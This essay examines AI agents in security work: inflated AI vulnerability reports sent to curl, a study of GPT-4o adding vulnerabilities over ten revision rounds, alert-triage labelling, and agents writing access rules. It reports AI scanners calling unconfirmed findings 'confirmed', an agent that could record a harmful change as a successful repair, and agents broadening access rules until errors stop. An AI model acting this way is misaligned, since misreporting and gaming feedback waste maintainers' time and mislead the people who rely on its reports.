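At the start of 2026, many of the reports curl received described problems that didn't exist. The project closed its bug bounty, which paid for valid reports, on 1 February. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* notes that invented reports were still arriving in the new inbox. By spring they had almost stopped. The newer reports usually describe real behaviour in great detail and often include a working demonstration, but they overstate how much the behaviour matters.

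The Mythos scan listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", although nobody outside the scan had confirmed them. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three described shortcomings that the documentation already mentioned, and the team classed the fifth as an ordinary bug. In one week of April, the project had confirmed one of seven new reports, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*.

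The largest sample came in November, when an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities.

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Claim the wrong way round | 1 |

The service had found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but only 5 (11%) were vulnerabilities. A demonstration can confirm that a problem is real, but not that it is a vulnerability. If a crash requires a combination of settings that no application would use, the report may be of little value to users even if the demonstration works.

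The report in the last row described curl's correct behaviour as the flaw and recommended the opposite, which would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. An agent allowed to apply its own suggestions would have made curl less safe and recorded the change as a successful repair.

Maintainers' verdicts are the best labels available here, but they change. In April, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then reclassified it as a bug, as he describes in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. By November the project had deliberately raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Part of the low confirmation rate therefore reflects the new threshold rather than the quality of the reports.

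This feedback is also scarce. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, about twice the rate of 2025. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, describes how the maintainers stopped accepting reports for all of July. From 26 October, they asked people to submit less serious reports in public so that others could help assess them. An agent that submits every suspicion and waits for corrections uses up the time of the people who correct it. It would do better to submit a short description and a demonstration, and leave the severity open.

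These accounts come from one project, curl, which is unusually well tested, so scans of other software may find more serious flaws. Stenberg thinks AI tools are much better at finding flaws than older code analysers and that projects should use them.

### Code in which nobody has found a flaw

When an agent judges code to be safe, its evidence is usually that a search found no flaws. The value of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw if one existed, and that likelihood is hard to estimate for a new kind of flaw.

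Even the organisers of a test may not know all the flaws in it. The AI Cyber Challenge had a list of planted flaws, but the seven systems also found 25 that weren't on it. Counting every report outside the list as a false alarm would have penalised the systems for finding them.

In May, Stenberg wrote that all the vulnerabilities found in curl in the last few years had been low or medium severity. By early October, the project was preparing an early release to fix a high-severity one. Stenberg withheld the details until users could install the fix, so it is unclear whether the flaw existed when curl was scanned in May. Either way, several years of finding only low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities had not ruled out a more serious one.

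An agent can still report what it examined, which tools it used and how long it spent. The next reviewer can start from that report, whereas a claim that the code is secure may discourage anyone from looking.

### Ten rounds of improvement

Without a reliable test for security, an agent asked to improve a program can't tell when to stop. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, tested what happens if it continues. They started with ten C and Java programs for tasks such as storing passwords and checking permissions. Expert reviewers and static analysers, which look for faults in code without running it, had found no vulnerabilities in these programs.

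GPT-4o then revised each program ten times, each time starting from the previous version. The researchers repeated this with four kinds of prompt, which asked for faster code, more features, better security or just better code. They checked each of the 400 resulting versions with analysers and manual review. The model never received the findings, and no person corrected the code between rounds.

Versions had an average of 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. Requests for features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities, requests for speed to 124, general requests to 67 and requests for security to 38. In one sequence, the model removed a check on memory limits in the first round to make the program faster.

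The 387 vulnerabilities average just under ten for each of the 40 sequences. If the late versions contained 6.2 on average, the model apparently left in place most of the vulnerabilities it introduced. Requests for security reduced the number in 27% of rounds, mostly early ones, but later rounds often cancelled the gain. The model sometimes replaced standard encryption functions with its own versions, or added layers of protection that didn't work properly together.

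The programs started with almost nothing to repair, so the direction of the result follows from the gain condition for self-correction. The experiment therefore doesn't show that revision would make insecure code worse. Some of the increase in vulnerabilities also comes from the larger amount of code, since new features create new places for mistakes. Across the experiment, a 10% rise in complexity accompanied a 14.3% rise in vulnerabilities. The experiment included no comparison with human programmers making the same changes.

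The study used one model from 2024, and its abstract reports a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds but doesn't give the counts behind it. Shukla and colleagues recommend human review after at most three automatic rounds. They didn't test that limit, and the programs already had about two vulnerabilities each in the first rounds. They also didn't test the obvious alternative of giving the analysers' findings to the model after each round.

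### Who labels the alerts

Security tools produce more warnings than people can investigate, so agents increasingly sort them into real problems and false alarms. A crash can sometimes confirm that a warning is real, but it can't show that one is a false alarm.

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge sent teams 13 alerts in the format of a static analyser, 8 valid and 5 invalid. Three teams relied mainly on matching each alert to a crash their system had already found. This gave them no way to identify the invalid alerts, because a missing crash could mean either that the alert was false or that their search had failed. One of the three, the eventual winner, matched two of the invalid alerts to crashes and wrongly reported them as valid.

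Two teams that asked a language model to judge every alert got 10 and 9 of the 13 right. Answering "valid" every time would have got 8 right, so the test is too small to show that either system could tell valid alerts from invalid ones. Some of the "invalid" labels may also be wrong, because the organisers' list of flaws was incomplete.

In a company, the label an agent is scored against is often an analyst's earlier decision, so a high score means that the agent agrees with the analysts. If an analyst dismissed a real intrusion, an agent that recognises it loses points. The mistake may never be found, because people rarely reopen closed alerts.

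Overall accuracy can also hide the failures that matter. If one alert in a hundred is real, an agent that dismisses everything is 99% accurate. A better test is to have people thoroughly investigate a random sample of the alerts the agent dismissed. If they check 300 and find no real problem, the $3/n$ rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the dismissed alerts were real. But if the agent dismissed 10,000 alerts, it could still have missed up to about 100 real problems.

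### When the access rule is wrong

A policy check like those in *LEANGUARD* and *NOMOS* can enforce an access rule perfectly and still leave a system insecure, because the rule may be wrong. If a company lets its support staff read customer records, and the list of support staff still includes a contractor who left last year, the check will correctly allow every request from the contractor's account.

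An agent that writes such rules gets one-sided feedback. Let $N$ be the set of requests that people need to make and $R$ the set that the rule allows. The agent receives an error or a complaint only about requests in

$$N \setminus R,$$

the ones that people need but the rule blocks. Requests in $R \setminus N$, which the rule allows but nobody needs, go through without an error. If the agent keeps revising until the errors stop, every correction makes the rule broader. A rule that allows everything would end the loop at once.

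Testing a rule on past successful work has the same weakness. Yu and colleagues caught a reversed rule in *NOMOS* because it would have blocked correct payment requests. An overly permissive rule would have blocked none of them, so it would have passed the test.

The agent therefore also needs a list of requests that the rule must refuse, written by someone who knows what the data is for. A harness can test these requests whenever the agent edits the rule and reject any version that allows one. It can also compare the permissions the rule grants with those people have used, and refer the unused ones to the data's owner. An unused permission isn't necessarily a mistake, since staff may need emergency access only once every few years.

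Many access rules have an advantage over ordinary programs because they are simple enough for software to prove a statement about every possible request, for example that no contractor can read payment details. The proof covers requests that nobody thought to test, but it still relies on an accurate list of contractors and on someone having decided that contractors shouldn't have access.
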